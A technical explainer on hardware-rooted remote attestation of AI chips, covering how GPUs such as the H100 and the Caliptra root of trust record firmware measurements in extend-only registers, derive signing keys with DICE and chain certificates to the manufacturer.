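# Hardware-Rooted Attestation of AI Chips: How Measurements Are Stored, Checked Again and Signed

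## What a signed measurement is and what it can prove

Remote attestation lets a computer, or a single chip inside one, give a distant party evidence of what it is and what code it has loaded. The chip records a measurement, usually a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. It then signs the measurement with a private key held in its hardware. The distant party checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. Cloud customers now use remote attestation on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most machine learning, because those chips hold valuable models and data and are usually in someone else's building.

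Suppose a company rents a GPU to run a model it has trained. Anyone who controls the machine may be able to copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Before sending the weights, the company wants to know that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA H100 and not a software imitation, and that it runs the firmware NVIDIA released and not a version altered to leak memory. The company cannot physically inspect the server. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer protects a model from the customer who bought the device. The manufacturer's service releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only after the device passes attestation.

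Attestation is older than its use on GPUs. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, designed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements of a computer's start-up code and signs them on request. The first deployed version dates from 2003, laptops with a TPM went on sale in 2006, and Windows 11 requires the second generation. Processor makers later built attestation into the processor itself, and NVIDIA brought it to data-centre GPUs. Intel (2026) says its attestation service supports the H100 and its successor, the B200, but still calls the protected GPU a relatively new concept. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers attestation for parts that connect GPUs, including a switch chip and several generations of network card. In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical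 standards for the internet, issued the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues as RFC 9334, and NVIDIA's documents use its terms.

### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. The US standards agency NIST's reference page *Hash Functions* lists the properties that an approved function should have, and two of them matter most here. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. An outsider who wants to replace NVIDIA's firmware without changing its measurement has to find a second preimage, because the genuine firmware already exists. A dishonest firmware author has an easier task and needs only a collision, because the author can create both a harmless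 image and a harmful one, submit the harmless one for approval, and install the other.

Finding a second preimage is much harder than finding a collision. For SHA-384, NIST gives a strength of 384 bits against second preimages and 192 bits against collisions, which means roughly 2^384 and 2^192 operations. NVIDIA uses SHA-384 to measure components on its server boards, such as the image of the controller that manages the server. The older SHA-1, which the first generation of TPMs required, offers less than 80 bits of strength against collisions, and NIST has disallowed it for digital signatures since the end of 2013.

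Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show where it came from. A message authentication code is a short tag computed from the message and a secret key that sender and receiver share. Nobody without the key should be able to produce a valid tag for a new message. The weakness for attestation is that anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so a receiver cannot use it to convince a third party, and a thief who steals a list of keys can imitate every device on it. Birkholz and colleagues allow verifiers to hold shared keys, but require the key store to resist unauthorized reading as well as alteration.

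A digital signature scheme uses a private key to sign and a public key, which the owner can publish freely, to check the signature. Signatures must be unforgeable, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes as preventing anyone without the private key from producing a valid signature on a different message. The company in the example could give a signed report to an insurer or a regulator, who could check it again but couldn't forge one. NVIDIA's board components sign with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm that the NIST standard specifies.

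A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the message, not who that holder is. NIST points out that anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate is a statement, signed by a party the checker already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given owner. For a chip, the manufacturer usually signs the certificate. The issuer can later withdraw it, so a careful checker also confirms that it is still valid.

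The last part is the nonce, a random number that the checker sends and the device must include in what it signs. Without one, a dishonest operator could save a good report, install altered firmware and then send the saved report again. The nonce has to be unpredictable, or the operator could collect signed answers in advance. Inquiries about whether a certificate has been withdrawn need the same protection. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a field in the company's attestation results that shows whether the nonce in the reply about a certificate matches the one in the inquiry.

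### Who does what in an exchange

RFC 9334 assigns these operations to roles. It calls the device the "attester" and the signed report "evidence". One exchange in the example runs as follows.

1. The endorser, here NVIDIA as manufacturer, signs a certificate stating that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine H100. It does this once, before the chip is sold.
2. The supplier of reference values, again NVIDIA, publishes the measurements that each firmware release should produce.
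3. The device receives a nonce from the verifier, signs its measurements and the nonce together with its attestation key, and returns the report.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, compares the measurements with the reference values, and signs an attestation result.
5. The relying party, the company that owns the weights, checks the verifier's signature, applies its own policy and releases the decryption key, or refuses to.

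The report can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its report to the verifier, gets the attestation result back and presents it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the report from the device and forwards it to the verifier. In both models, the relying party distrusts the device by default and grants access only if the result is satisfactory. The procedure works because access depends on the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a verifier that only logs reports where nobody reads them does nothing for security.

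One organization may hold several roles, and with GPUs one usually does. In the arrangement Intel documents, Intel's service checks the report from the server's main processor and passes the GPU's report to NVIDIA's verification service. That service compares the measurements with "golden measurements" in a store that NVIDIA also runs. Customers can use a local verifier for the GPU instead, but it still fetches the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Both companies sign parts of the final result, but Intel does not independently check the GPU. The customer therefore trusts NVIDIA as endorser, supplier of reference values and, by default, verifier.

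### Secure boot, measured boot and confidential computing

Intel's sample result covers a pair of Blackwell GPUs, the same generation as the B200. For each chip, it shows that the signature is valid, the nonce matches and the measurements agree with the reference values. It also shows that secure boot is on and debugging is off. Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing are easy to confuse with one another.

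Secure boot is enforced inside the device. Each stage of start-up checks the signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. This process checks only whether an approved party signed the code, and it gives no information to anyone outside the device. An old firmware version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, so secure boot will run it unless the device also blocks old versions.

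In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, stores the hash and then runs that stage, whatever the hash is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a computer whose read-only start-up code measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel. The verifier decides whether the measurements are acceptable. It can be stricter than the device, for example by rejecting an old version that secure boot allowed. Attestation depends on measured boot, which produces the record that is signed.

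Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. A confidential virtual machine runs in memory that the processor encrypts and isolates, so the host's operating system cannot read it. NVIDIA describes attestation as the gatekeeper to this mode, since the customer first verifies the hardware and then relies on the isolation to protect the data. The company with the weights needs both, because a GPU could be genuine and run exactly the right firmware but still expose the weights to the host if the isolation were off. Intel adds that a GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor to form a complete protected environment. The virtual machine exchanges keys with the GPU and sends data to it over an encrypted channel. Even then, the Trusted Computing Group notes, a malicious host can infer what happens inside from side channels, which are indirect traces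 of the computation.

### What the verifier may conclude

The report contains the measurement m, which is a hash of the firmware, the nonce n, and a signature over both. NVIDIA says attestation "cryptographically proves" that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware. The proof is conditional, because each check supplies one step of it and depends on its own assumption.

| The verifier checks that | It may conclude that | Provided that |
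|---|---|---|
| the certificate leads back to the manufacturer | the public key belongs to a genuine chip | the manufacturer certifies only keys held in its own chips |
| the signature on m and n is valid | this chip signed m and n | the private key is secret and the signature scheme unforgeable |
| n is the nonce just sent | the chip signed after the verifier sent n | the nonce was unpredictable and new |
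| m equals the reference value | the chip held the released firmware when it took the measurement | the measuring code was honest and the hash function sound |

A signed measurement shows that a device the manufacturer vouches for was in the reported state when it was measured, provided that the key is secret, the measuring code works correctly, the hash function is secure and the nonce is fresh.

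"Honest" measuring code hashes what is actually there and reports the true result. Cryptography cannot guarantee this, because a signature on a false measurement is just as valid as one on a true measurement. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require isolation between the code that measures and the code being measured, so that the measured code can neither forge a report about itself nor alter an earlier record. Chips commonly keep the record in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. The chain of measurements starts with a piece of code that nothing else measures, called the root of trust, and the verifier has only the endorser's assurance that this code is honest.

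The mathematical assumptions behind signatures can weaken over time. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its signature standard, including ECDSA, to withstand a large quantum computer. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased AI models had led them to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any attestation scheme is affected. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses. However, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that separate Anthropic research weakened the mathematics behind two of them, though without a practical break. The US National Security Agency has told operators of national security systems to speed up the change and to triage equipment that they cannot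 patch. Chips whose signing algorithm is fixed in read-only code fall into this group, and they may stay in service for years.

### What does not follow

A matching measurement shows that the firmware is the code behind the reference value, but that code may still contain bugs. An intruder who exploits a bug after start-up can change what the chip does without changing the start-up measurement. The Trusted Computing Group assumes that most software will always contain bugs, and values attestation partly as a way to confirm that every machine has received a fix. It also argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit. If a government compelled a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build, a customer who saw only an unexplained hash could not tell that the build was compromised. A public log of released software would prevent the provider from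 deploying the build secretly, though it would not guarantee that anyone had inspected it.

A mismatch does not necessarily mean tampering, either. NVIDIA introduced a repair for some Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changed the chips' measurements, and older drivers did not recognize the new values, so sound GPUs failed attestation. Such false alarms can be expensive. The Trusted Computing Group observes that hardware worth millions can be condemned because of one bad signal.

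A signed measurement also does not prove that the device is still in the reported state. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a device may change immediately after it produces a report. The measurement may also be older than the report, because the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. A GPU that measured its firmware at start-up three weeks ago can sign that old value with today's nonce. Their remedy is for the device to report d, the length of time it held the value before signing. If the verifier sent the nonce at time s and examined the report at time r, the device signed between those times, so the measurement is at most (r − s) + d old. The verifier reads r and s from its own clock but relies on the device for d, so this bound, too, depends on trustworthy code inside the chip.

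Finally, the report does not show that the workload was permitted. A GPU serving a chatbot and a GPU training a model in breach of a licence can start from the same firmware and return the same measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that the kernel could extend the chain one level further by measuring an application before running it. The verifier would then have a hash of the program but would still need a reference value to distinguish permitted programs from forbidden ones.

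## How a chip records measurements and keeps them from being altered

A chip starts recording measurements as soon as it powers on, before it loads any software that an attacker could have changed. The first code it runs sits in read-only memory (ROM), which the factory fixes in the silicon. This code is the root of trust, and the measured boot starts from it.

1. The ROM code copies the next stage, usually from flash memory, into memory inside the chip.
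2. It computes the hash of that copy.
3. It adds the hash to the chip's add-only measurement register.
4. It hands control to the copy.
5. The new stage does the same for the stage after it, and so on until the chip is ready for work.

Suppose an attacker replaces the third stage. The second stage is still genuine, so it records the true hash of the replacement before running it. The attacker's code can then record false hashes for the fourth and fifth stages, but its own hash is already in the register. The method works if the code before the first bad stage measures correctly and the bad stage cannot remove its own hash.

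The same code can run on a chip in different states, so hashing the code alone is not enough. Engineers use a chip's debug port to read its registers and step through its programs. If the port were open while the chip was in use, an operator could read a customer's unencrypted data while every firmware hash remained correct. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification of an open root of trust for data-centre chips, therefore requires measuring the debug setting as well as the code. It adds that the root of trust must control a setting to measure it, because otherwise another part of the chip could report one value and apply a different one.

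Caliptra's debug setting can also change from locked to unlocked without a full restart, which would leave an outdated "locked" entry in the record. The hardware therefore erases Caliptra's secrets before it opens the debug port, so a chip in debug mode cannot sign with its normal keys. Only a full restart from power-on (a cold boot) locks the port again.

### The update rule and the event log

A chip has few registers and many things to measure, so it combines each new measurement with the value already in the register:

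R_new = H(R_old || m)

Here R_old is the register's current value, m is the new measurement, || joins the two end to end, and H is a hash function. Engineers call this update "extending" the register. The register starts at zero, and the chip has no command that writes a chosen value into it.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Replace the hash with R_new = (31 R_old + m) mod 97, where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. Three stages with measurements 12, 45 and 8 give:

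- 31 × 0 + 12 = 12, so the register holds 12
- 31 × 12 + 45 = 417, which leaves a remainder of 29
- 31 × 29 + 8 = 907, which leaves a remainder of 34

| Measurements, in order | Register after each one |
|---|---|
| 12, 45, 8 | 12, 29, 34 |
| 45, 12, 8 (first two swapped) | 45, 49, 72 |
| 12, 46, 8 (second one changed) | 12, 30, 65 |
| 12, 46, 74 (last one chosen by an attacker) | 12, 30, 34 |

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. The last row shows a successful attack. A malicious second stage, with measurement 46, cannot remove its own entry, but it controls what the chip adds next. It searches for a number m such that 31 × 30 + m leaves a remainder of 34, and finds 74. The register ends at 34, as it does after a clean boot, so the attacker can show the verifier the clean boot's list of 12, 45, 8.

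A real hash function has to make that calculation infeasible. Caliptra's registers are 384 bits long and use SHA-384, which meets this requirement by a wide margin.

A verifier cannot determine from the final value alone which components the chip measured or how many. The device or its host therefore keeps an event log, which lists the measurements in order. To replay the log, the verifier starts from zero, applies the update rule to each entry and compares the result with the register value in the signed report. If the two match, the log is complete and in the right order, and the verifier can check each entry against its reference value.

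The log itself needs no protection, because a forger can't feasibly produce a different log that gives the same final register value. If two such logs were compared backwards from the end, then at the first step where they differed, two different inputs to the hash function would have given the same output. This is a collision, which is infeasible to find. If one log were longer and its end matched the whole of the shorter one, some hash output would have to equal the all-zero starting value, which is also infeasible to arrange. An operator can still delete the log, but the verifier then can't account for the register value and should refuse the device.

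Replay also fails if the log leaves out a measurement. On some Intel machines, the processor hashes the firmware and extends the registers before any log exists. Dasharo, an open firmware project, explains that the firmware must add the missing entries to the log afterwards. Data that changes from one boot to the next makes a register's final value unpredictable. The coreboot firmware records such data in a separate register, as its *Measured Boot* describes, so that anyone can still calculate the others in advance.

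### Caliptra's stages and registers

Caliptra is a circuit block smaller than one square millimetre that designers build into a larger chip, such as a GPU or a network card. It has its own microcontroller, whose internals the rest of the chip cannot access. Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, and its circuit design and firmware are public.

Caliptra starts in three stages: the ROM, the first mutable code (the earliest code that is not fixed in the silicon) and the runtime firmware, which then serves requests from the rest of the chip. The ROM specification for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* gives the exact order of operations. The ROM first checks that both the manufacturer and the owner signed the firmware package. It then extends two registers, PCR0 and PCR1, four times each:

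1. with nine settings, including the debug state, the chip's stage of life (such as manufacturing or production) and whether protection against old firmware is off
2. with a hash of the manufacturer's public keys
3. with a hash of the owner's public keys
4. with a hash of the first mutable code

The ROM then locks both registers so that later code cannot clear them. The first mutable code records the runtime firmware in the same way, then starts it. Caliptra has 32 platform configuration registers (PCRs), a name that comes from the TPM.

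| Register | What extends it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | ROM | Settings, keys and first mutable code now in use |
| PCR1 | ROM | The same items, accumulated since the last cold boot |
| PCR2 | First mutable code | Runtime firmware now in use, and its manifest |
| PCR3 | First mutable code | The same items, accumulated since the last cold boot |
| PCR4 to PCR30 | Runtime firmware | Measurements that other parts of the chip add by command |
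| PCR31 | ROM and runtime firmware | Measurements that other parts of the chip "stash" |

The ROM also uses the value of PCR0 to derive the key that signs reports, so different settings or code produce a different key.

The rest of the chip uses the stash command to record its own measurements in Caliptra. In what the specification calls passive mode, the larger chip boots from its own ROM while Caliptra records the measurements. Before this ROM starts a piece of firmware, it hashes the firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra, and each later stage does the same for the next one. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* specifies that the command contains a 4-byte identifier, the 48-byte measurement, the firmware's security version number and a context field, which can hold, for example, a hash of the key that authenticated the version number. Caliptra extends the measurement into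 PCR31 and keeps a separate entry in its working memory for use in later certificates. Trusted Firmware-A's *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)* describes a similar design from Arm, in which a separate security block stores the boot measurements along with a description of each image.

Caliptra's ROM can accept eight measurements before the runtime firmware starts. A ninth causes a fatal error, and the chip must then keep attestation off until the next cold boot. Otherwise, it could issue a report that looked complete but left out code that was running. The runtime firmware turns attestation off by zeroing out the secret used to derive its signing key. The chip can still start so that engineers can diagnose the fault, but its reports fail the certificate check.

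### Components that nobody measures

Caliptra stores the hashes it receives but cannot check whether the rest of the chip computed them correctly or skipped a component. CHIPS Alliance's table of threats includes a chip that sends manipulated measurements, but the countermeasure entry is blank.

A component can also go unmeasured on purpose. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* states that, for stability, PCR0 in the virtual TPM of a Google virtual machine does not cover the entire firmware image, although the Trusted Computing Group's specification says it should. A verifier that assumes PCR0 follows the specification would wrongly treat the uncovered code as checked.

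The verifier can guard against omissions by keeping a list of every component that should appear and rejecting any log that lacks one. This requires the manufacturer to document what each register covers. The check does not catch false entries, because a dishonest component can record the expected hash and run something else.

Chip designers can deal with false entries by having the root of trust do more of the work. In Caliptra's newer subsystem mode, Caliptra receives the first updatable firmware for the chip's main control unit and checks it before letting the unit run it. For later images, the owner can supply a signed list of up to 127 approved hashes, and Caliptra's runtime firmware approves or rejects each image by checking it against the list. In Caliptra's first generation, the rest of the chip had to enforce Caliptra's decisions, so a chip designed or altered to ignore a rejection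 could still run the image.

### Registers that restart without a reboot

Data-centre operators avoid restarting machines, so Caliptra can replace its own runtime firmware while the rest of the chip keeps working. During each update, the ROM clears PCR0 and PCR2, and Caliptra refills them with the current values. If the chip had only these registers, an operator could install a vulnerable version, exploit it, then update to a sound version, and no record of the vulnerable one would remain.

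PCR1 and PCR3 prevent this because they keep accumulating measurements until the next cold boot. CHIPS Alliance gives an example in which firmware versions A and C are sound and B is known to be bad. A verifier wants to know whether a chip now running C has run B since its last cold boot.

1. The verifier checks the certificates to confirm that the chip is genuine and that the first mutable code is sound.
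2. It confirms that C is running now, because it depends on the running firmware to read PCR3 honestly.
3. It replays the log and compares the result with PCR3.
4. It searches the log for B.

If B ran, it could have altered the deposits in Caliptra's working memory, but it could not have erased its own entry from PCR3 or changed how C reads that register. The entries in PCR3 are reliable because the first mutable code makes all of them, and the ROM rejects any update that would change that code without a cold boot. After each update, the new runtime firmware also checks that the deposits in working memory are consistent and turns off attestation if they are not.

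Other parts of the chip can also restart independently, so Caliptra counts restarts for each component. Suppose a component starts with firmware A when the counter is at 0, restarts once, moves to firmware B when the counter reaches 2, and then restarts twice more. The log needs only two entries, A at 0 and B at 2. From these entries and the final count of 4, the verifier can work out that the component loaded A, A, B, B, B and recompute the register from that sequence.

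Caliptra's log covers only the measurements it makes during its boot, and each update erases the log. An operator who does not save a copy before updating will have a PCR3 value that nobody can replay. Software that extends PCR4 to PCR30 by command has to keep its own log from the start.

CHIPS Alliance also defines a reset counter for every register, and Caliptra returns these counters with the signed register values. But the specification describes the signature as covering only the register values and the nonce, so a verifier should not treat the counters as proof.

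By contrast, some TPM registers in ordinary computers can be reset without a reboot, but only when the processor performs a special launch sequence. The processor marks this sequence in hardware so that normal software cannot imitate it.

### The H100's boot order

NVIDIA has published no comparable specification for the H100. In 2026 Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the boot from outside. These researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to trace its exchanges with the chip. They then compared the results with patents, a conference talk and an NVIDIA engineer's reply on the company's developer forum. The engineer described the chain as "roughly" an external controller, if the board has one, followed by three processors on the chip:

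- the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts from its own ROM
- the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU
- SEC2, a security processor used in confidential computing

The Linux kernel's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, written for a newer open driver, gives another account. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
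| The external controller and the FSP's ROM each check the FSP's firmware | The engineer's forum reply |
| The driver puts the GSP's first-stage firmware in system memory and sends the FSP its address, hash, public key and signature | Gu and colleagues traced it in the driver, and the Linux kernel page agrees |
| The FSP copies this firmware, checks the signature and starts it | Gu and colleagues infer it, because the FSP's firmware is closed; the Linux kernel page also describes the check |
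| The first stage loads, checks and starts the GSP's main firmware | The same |
| The GSP starts SEC2 | The forum reply only, because this step happens out of sight inside the chip |

The sources do not fully agree about SEC2's role in secure boot. According to the Linux kernel page, SEC2 plays no part in the secure boot of either the H100's generation or its successor, Blackwell. Gu and colleagues, however, found signs in NVIDIA's driver that the GSP can also start through SEC2 on Blackwell. Both could be right if Blackwell supports two routes. On the H100, SEC2 may start later, since the Linux page describes the boot only until the GSP's main firmware is running.

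The driver's message includes a public key, but the signature is useless if the chip accepts any key that comes with it. Caliptra's ROM checks the key against a hash stored in fuses, tiny links that the factory can set only once. The H100 presumably has a similar check, but the Linux kernel page does not describe one.

It is also unclear which processor produces the signed report. The conference talk names the FSP, the patents name SEC2, and the forum reply names a partition of the GSP. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 unimportant for security, because the customer has to trust both anyway. That is reasonable while all the firmware is sound, but if a flaw appeared in one processor, outsiders could not easily tell whether it affected the reports.

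The engineer describes the H100's measurement store as "basically just registers whose measurements can be extended", which suggests that it uses the same update rule as Caliptra. The report that Gu and colleagues extracted contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares each record with NVIDIA's reference value for it. With Caliptra, by contrast, outsiders can read the source code and calculate what the registers should contain.

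### Code that changes after its measurement

A measurement describes code at the moment the chip hashes it, but the chip runs the code later. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and an attacker can exploit it in two ways.

If a chip hashes a firmware image in outside memory during start-up and then reads it again to run it, an attacker who controls that memory can swap the image before the second read. The H100 has to guard against this because its driver puts firmware images in unprotected system memory. In the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, the FSP copies the first-stage image before checking its signature, and the first stage copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory before validating it. This order is safe if each stage checks its own copy rather than the original, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the firmware is closed.

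Caliptra also uses locks. The running firmware blocks further writes to the mailbox, the memory through which an update arrives, before the ROM examines the update. At start-up, the ROM also locks the memory that holds Caliptra's instructions before starting the first mutable code. Dasharo describes a simpler precaution, in which its firmware measures each part every time it reads that part from flash memory. The log contains repeated entries as a result, but if someone changes the contents between two reads, the second hash will differ from the first.

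The second way is to exploit a bug in code that is already running. Locking the instruction memory does not always stop this, because an intruder may be able to take over a program by corrupting only the data that determines which instruction runs next. The main remedy is to fix the bug and have the verifier reject the old version. The verifier can also require a recent cold boot, which removes an intruder present only in working memory, but the intruder can return if the bug remains. Detecting a change while the chip keeps running requires measuring the memory again.

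### Flaws in the first code

Nothing measures the ROM before it runs, and the manufacturer cannot change it once the chip is made. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the ROM can falsify the record from the first entry, and every later measurement depends on that record.

The best time to find such a flaw is before manufacture. Caliptra's ROM is public, so anyone can inspect it. The security firm NCC Group (2023) audited the ROM, along with the first mutable code and the runtime firmware. Microsoft set the audit's goals, which included preventing attacks that undermine the measurement of firmware outside Caliptra.

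Some chips can load small patches from fuses early in the boot to make corrections after manufacture. A patch changes what the chip does, so it needs its own measurement. CHIPS Alliance requires the chip's control unit to record a measurement of any patch it loads before Caliptra's firmware starts. Without that measurement, a chip with a legitimate or malicious patch could return the same record as an unpatched chip.

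If no patch is possible, the operator first has to find the affected chips. Caliptra's runtime firmware can report the ROM's hash and revision, which is enough to identify affected chips that have not been compromised. An attacker who has exploited the flaw could falsify this report, because the flawed ROM starts the firmware that produces it. An external chip that checks the firmware separately can reduce the risk if the attack depends on altered firmware. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to revoke the affected chips' certificates so that verifiers stop accepting their reports.

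## How a chip gets a signing key that others can trust

A signed measurement identifies a chip only if the signing key exists in that chip and nowhere else. All chips of one model leave the production line with the same circuits and ROM, so the manufacturer has to give each one a random value. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard method for deriving a chip's signing keys from one such value, called the unique device secret (UDS).

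### Where the secret comes from

Many chips keep the secret in fuses, which the factory sets in a random pattern. Others use a physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns small accidental differences between chips into a number. For example, some memory cells tend to settle at 0 when the power comes on and others at 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. A few cells vary between starts, so the chip also needs correction data to recover the same number every time. Nobody has to write this kind of secret into the chip, and it disappears when the power goes off, but the factory could still read it during testing if the design allows it.

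Caliptra uses fuses. CHIPS Alliance allows three ways of producing the random value that goes into them, and the choice affects who could learn it:

- Caliptra's own random number generator produces the value. No outside machine has to know it, although the larger chip's fuse circuits still handle it.
- A machine in the factory produces the value and sends it to the chip. Anyone who controls that machine or intercepts the transfer can keep a copy.
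- Caliptra combines its own random number with one from the factory. A thief who has only the factory's number cannot work out the result.

Caliptra treats the fuse value as encrypted. At each cold boot, its hardware decrypts the value with a second key built into the circuit, derives the chip's first identity from the resulting secret, and then erases the secret. Someone who reads the fuses therefore also needs the built-in key to recover the secret. But a class of chips shares that key, so one leak would weaken the protection for all of them.

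CHIPS Alliance leaves factory security outside its specification and tells manufacturers to examine it themselves. For instance, they should ask whether the equipment that writes the fuses could put the same value into several chips, or could use the built-in key to expose the secret. A buyer cannot find this out by testing the chip, because a copied key produces equally valid signatures. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), the manufacturer or owner may know the secret, depending on how it got into the chip.

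### A new secret for each stage

If a chip generated its signing key from the UDS alone, genuine and altered firmware would sign with the same key. DICE avoids this by mixing the firmware's measurement into the secret. The usual tool is HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function. HMAC(k, m) hashes the message m together with the key k, then hashes the result with k again. For the first measured stage, whose measurement is m_1, the chip computes:

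S_1 = HMAC(UDS, m_1)

Each later stage repeats the step with the current secret in place of the UDS, as Google's *Open Profile for DICE* sets out:

S_(i+1) = HMAC(S_i, m_(i+1))

The chip then uses each secret as the random input for generating a key pair:

(private key_i, public key_i) = KeyGen(S_i)

The same secret always gives the same key pair, so the chip can recreate its keys at every start instead of storing them. The standard calls S_1 the compound device identifier because it depends on both the chip and the code. The Trusted Computing Group also permits an ordinary hash, H(UDS || m_1), but notes that HMAC protects the UDS better. Each manufacturer can choose either method, since the choice does not affect whether products work together. With both methods, the length of the UDS limits the strength of every derived key. If a 384-bit key is derived from a 128-bit UDS, an attacker still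 has only 2^128 possibilities to try.

A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of Linux developers, listed what each stage has to do before it hands over control:

1. It measures the code and configuration of the next stage.
2. It computes the next secret from its own secret and that measurement.
3. It generates the next stage's key pair and signs a certificate for the public key.
4. It erases its own secret and private key.

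The next stage receives its own secret but has no access to the one before it.

### What changes when the firmware changes

Caliptra follows this pattern with three successive secrets, one each for the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware. In the table below, the manufacturer first updates the runtime firmware and later the first mutable code. Each letter stands for a different key pair.

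| Key that belongs to | Original firmware | New runtime firmware | New first mutable code as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROM | A | A | A |
| First mutable code | B | B | E |
| Runtime firmware | C | D | F |

In the last column, the runtime firmware gets a new key even though its own code has not changed since the previous update. Electronic Design's *TCG Rolls the DICE for Automotive Security* explains that a change in one layer gives new secrets to that layer and all later ones. Inside the chip, the preceding stage signs the certificate for each new key, so the manufacturer does not have to certify it.

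Suppose an attacker replaces the original runtime firmware with malware. The first mutable code measures the malware, gives it the secret HMAC(S_B, m_bad), and certifies the resulting key together with the measurement m_bad. The malware can sign anything with this key, but the certificate identifies it as the wrong firmware. To sign as the original, it would need key C and therefore the secret HMAC(S_B, m_good). The attacker can look up m_good, the public hash of the genuine release, but can't compute the secret from it, because the first mutable code withholds S_B and knowing HMAC's output for one message doesn't help compute its output for another.

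The argument assumes that the earlier stage measures correctly and that nobody has stolen its secret. The damage from a theft depends on where it happens:

- With the runtime secret, a thief can sign as that runtime version on that chip. A patched version gets a new secret, but the thief can keep signing as the old one until verifiers reject it.
- With the first mutable code's secret, a thief can compute the key of any runtime version, including versions that the manufacturer has not yet released. Patching the runtime firmware is then useless, and the manufacturer has to change the first mutable code too.
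- With the UDS, a thief can compute all the keys in the table for any firmware. No firmware update can repair this.

Caliptra makes such thefts harder by keeping secrets and private keys in hardware storage called the key vault. Software can use the keys to sign but cannot read them.

DICE also has a gap below the first measured stage. The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers make the DICE code updatable, and an update does not normally change the derived secrets. A customer could not detect a harmful update from the keys, so they have to trust the manufacturer's update process. Caliptra avoids that risk by keeping its derivation code in ROM.

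### From the chip's key to the manufacturer's root

Outsiders can't trust a derived key until someone vouches for it. During manufacture, Caliptra generates its first key pair from the UDS. It then creates a certificate signing request containing the public key and signs the request with the private key. Factory equipment reads the request and passes it to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that holds the manufacturer's signing key. The module returns a certificate.

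An attacker who controls the connection between the chip and the module could submit a request for their own key, and the manufacturer would certify it even though it had never been inside a genuine chip. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra 1.0 did not fully address this attack on its own, and version 2.0 adds protection against changes to the request.

The resulting key is Caliptra's initial device identity, or IDevID. Caliptra derives three further identities and signs their certificates itself:

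| Identity | New ingredient in its secret | Key that signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID (initial device identity) | The UDS | Manufacturer's |
| LDevID (local device identity) | Random values added by the owner | IDevID |
| First mutable code's alias key | Hash of that code, debug and other security settings, owner's public key | LDevID |
| Runtime alias key | Hash of the runtime firmware | First mutable code's alias key |

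The chain ends in a certificate for a key that Caliptra can use to sign on behalf of other parts of the chip. The manufacturer adds one or more certificates of its own above the IDevID.

The H100 has a shorter chain on the chip. Gu and colleagues extracted the whole chain and found five certificates:

1. The attestation certificate contains the public key that checks the GPU's reports. The device identity key signs it.
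2. The device identity certificate identifies one particular GPU. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs it.
3. The provisioner certificate identifies that authority.
4. The model certificate comes between the provisioner and the root.
5. The root certificate is signed with its own key, so a verifier has to obtain a trustworthy copy in advance.

The first two come from the GPU and the other three from the driver. The factory burns the H100's device identity key into fuses, and the key never changes. The chip derives the attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, so altered firmware should produce a different attestation key, as it does in Caliptra. NVIDIA has not published the formula for this derivation.

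The intermediate certificates limit the damage from a leaked key. A manufacturer can keep the root key offline and use it only to certify a few lower keys, one of which the factory uses every day. If the factory's key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke that key's certificate and keep the root. Revoking it also invalidates the certificate chain of every genuine chip certified with that key, and those chips need new certificates before verifiers will accept them again.

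### Revocation, owners' certificates and resale

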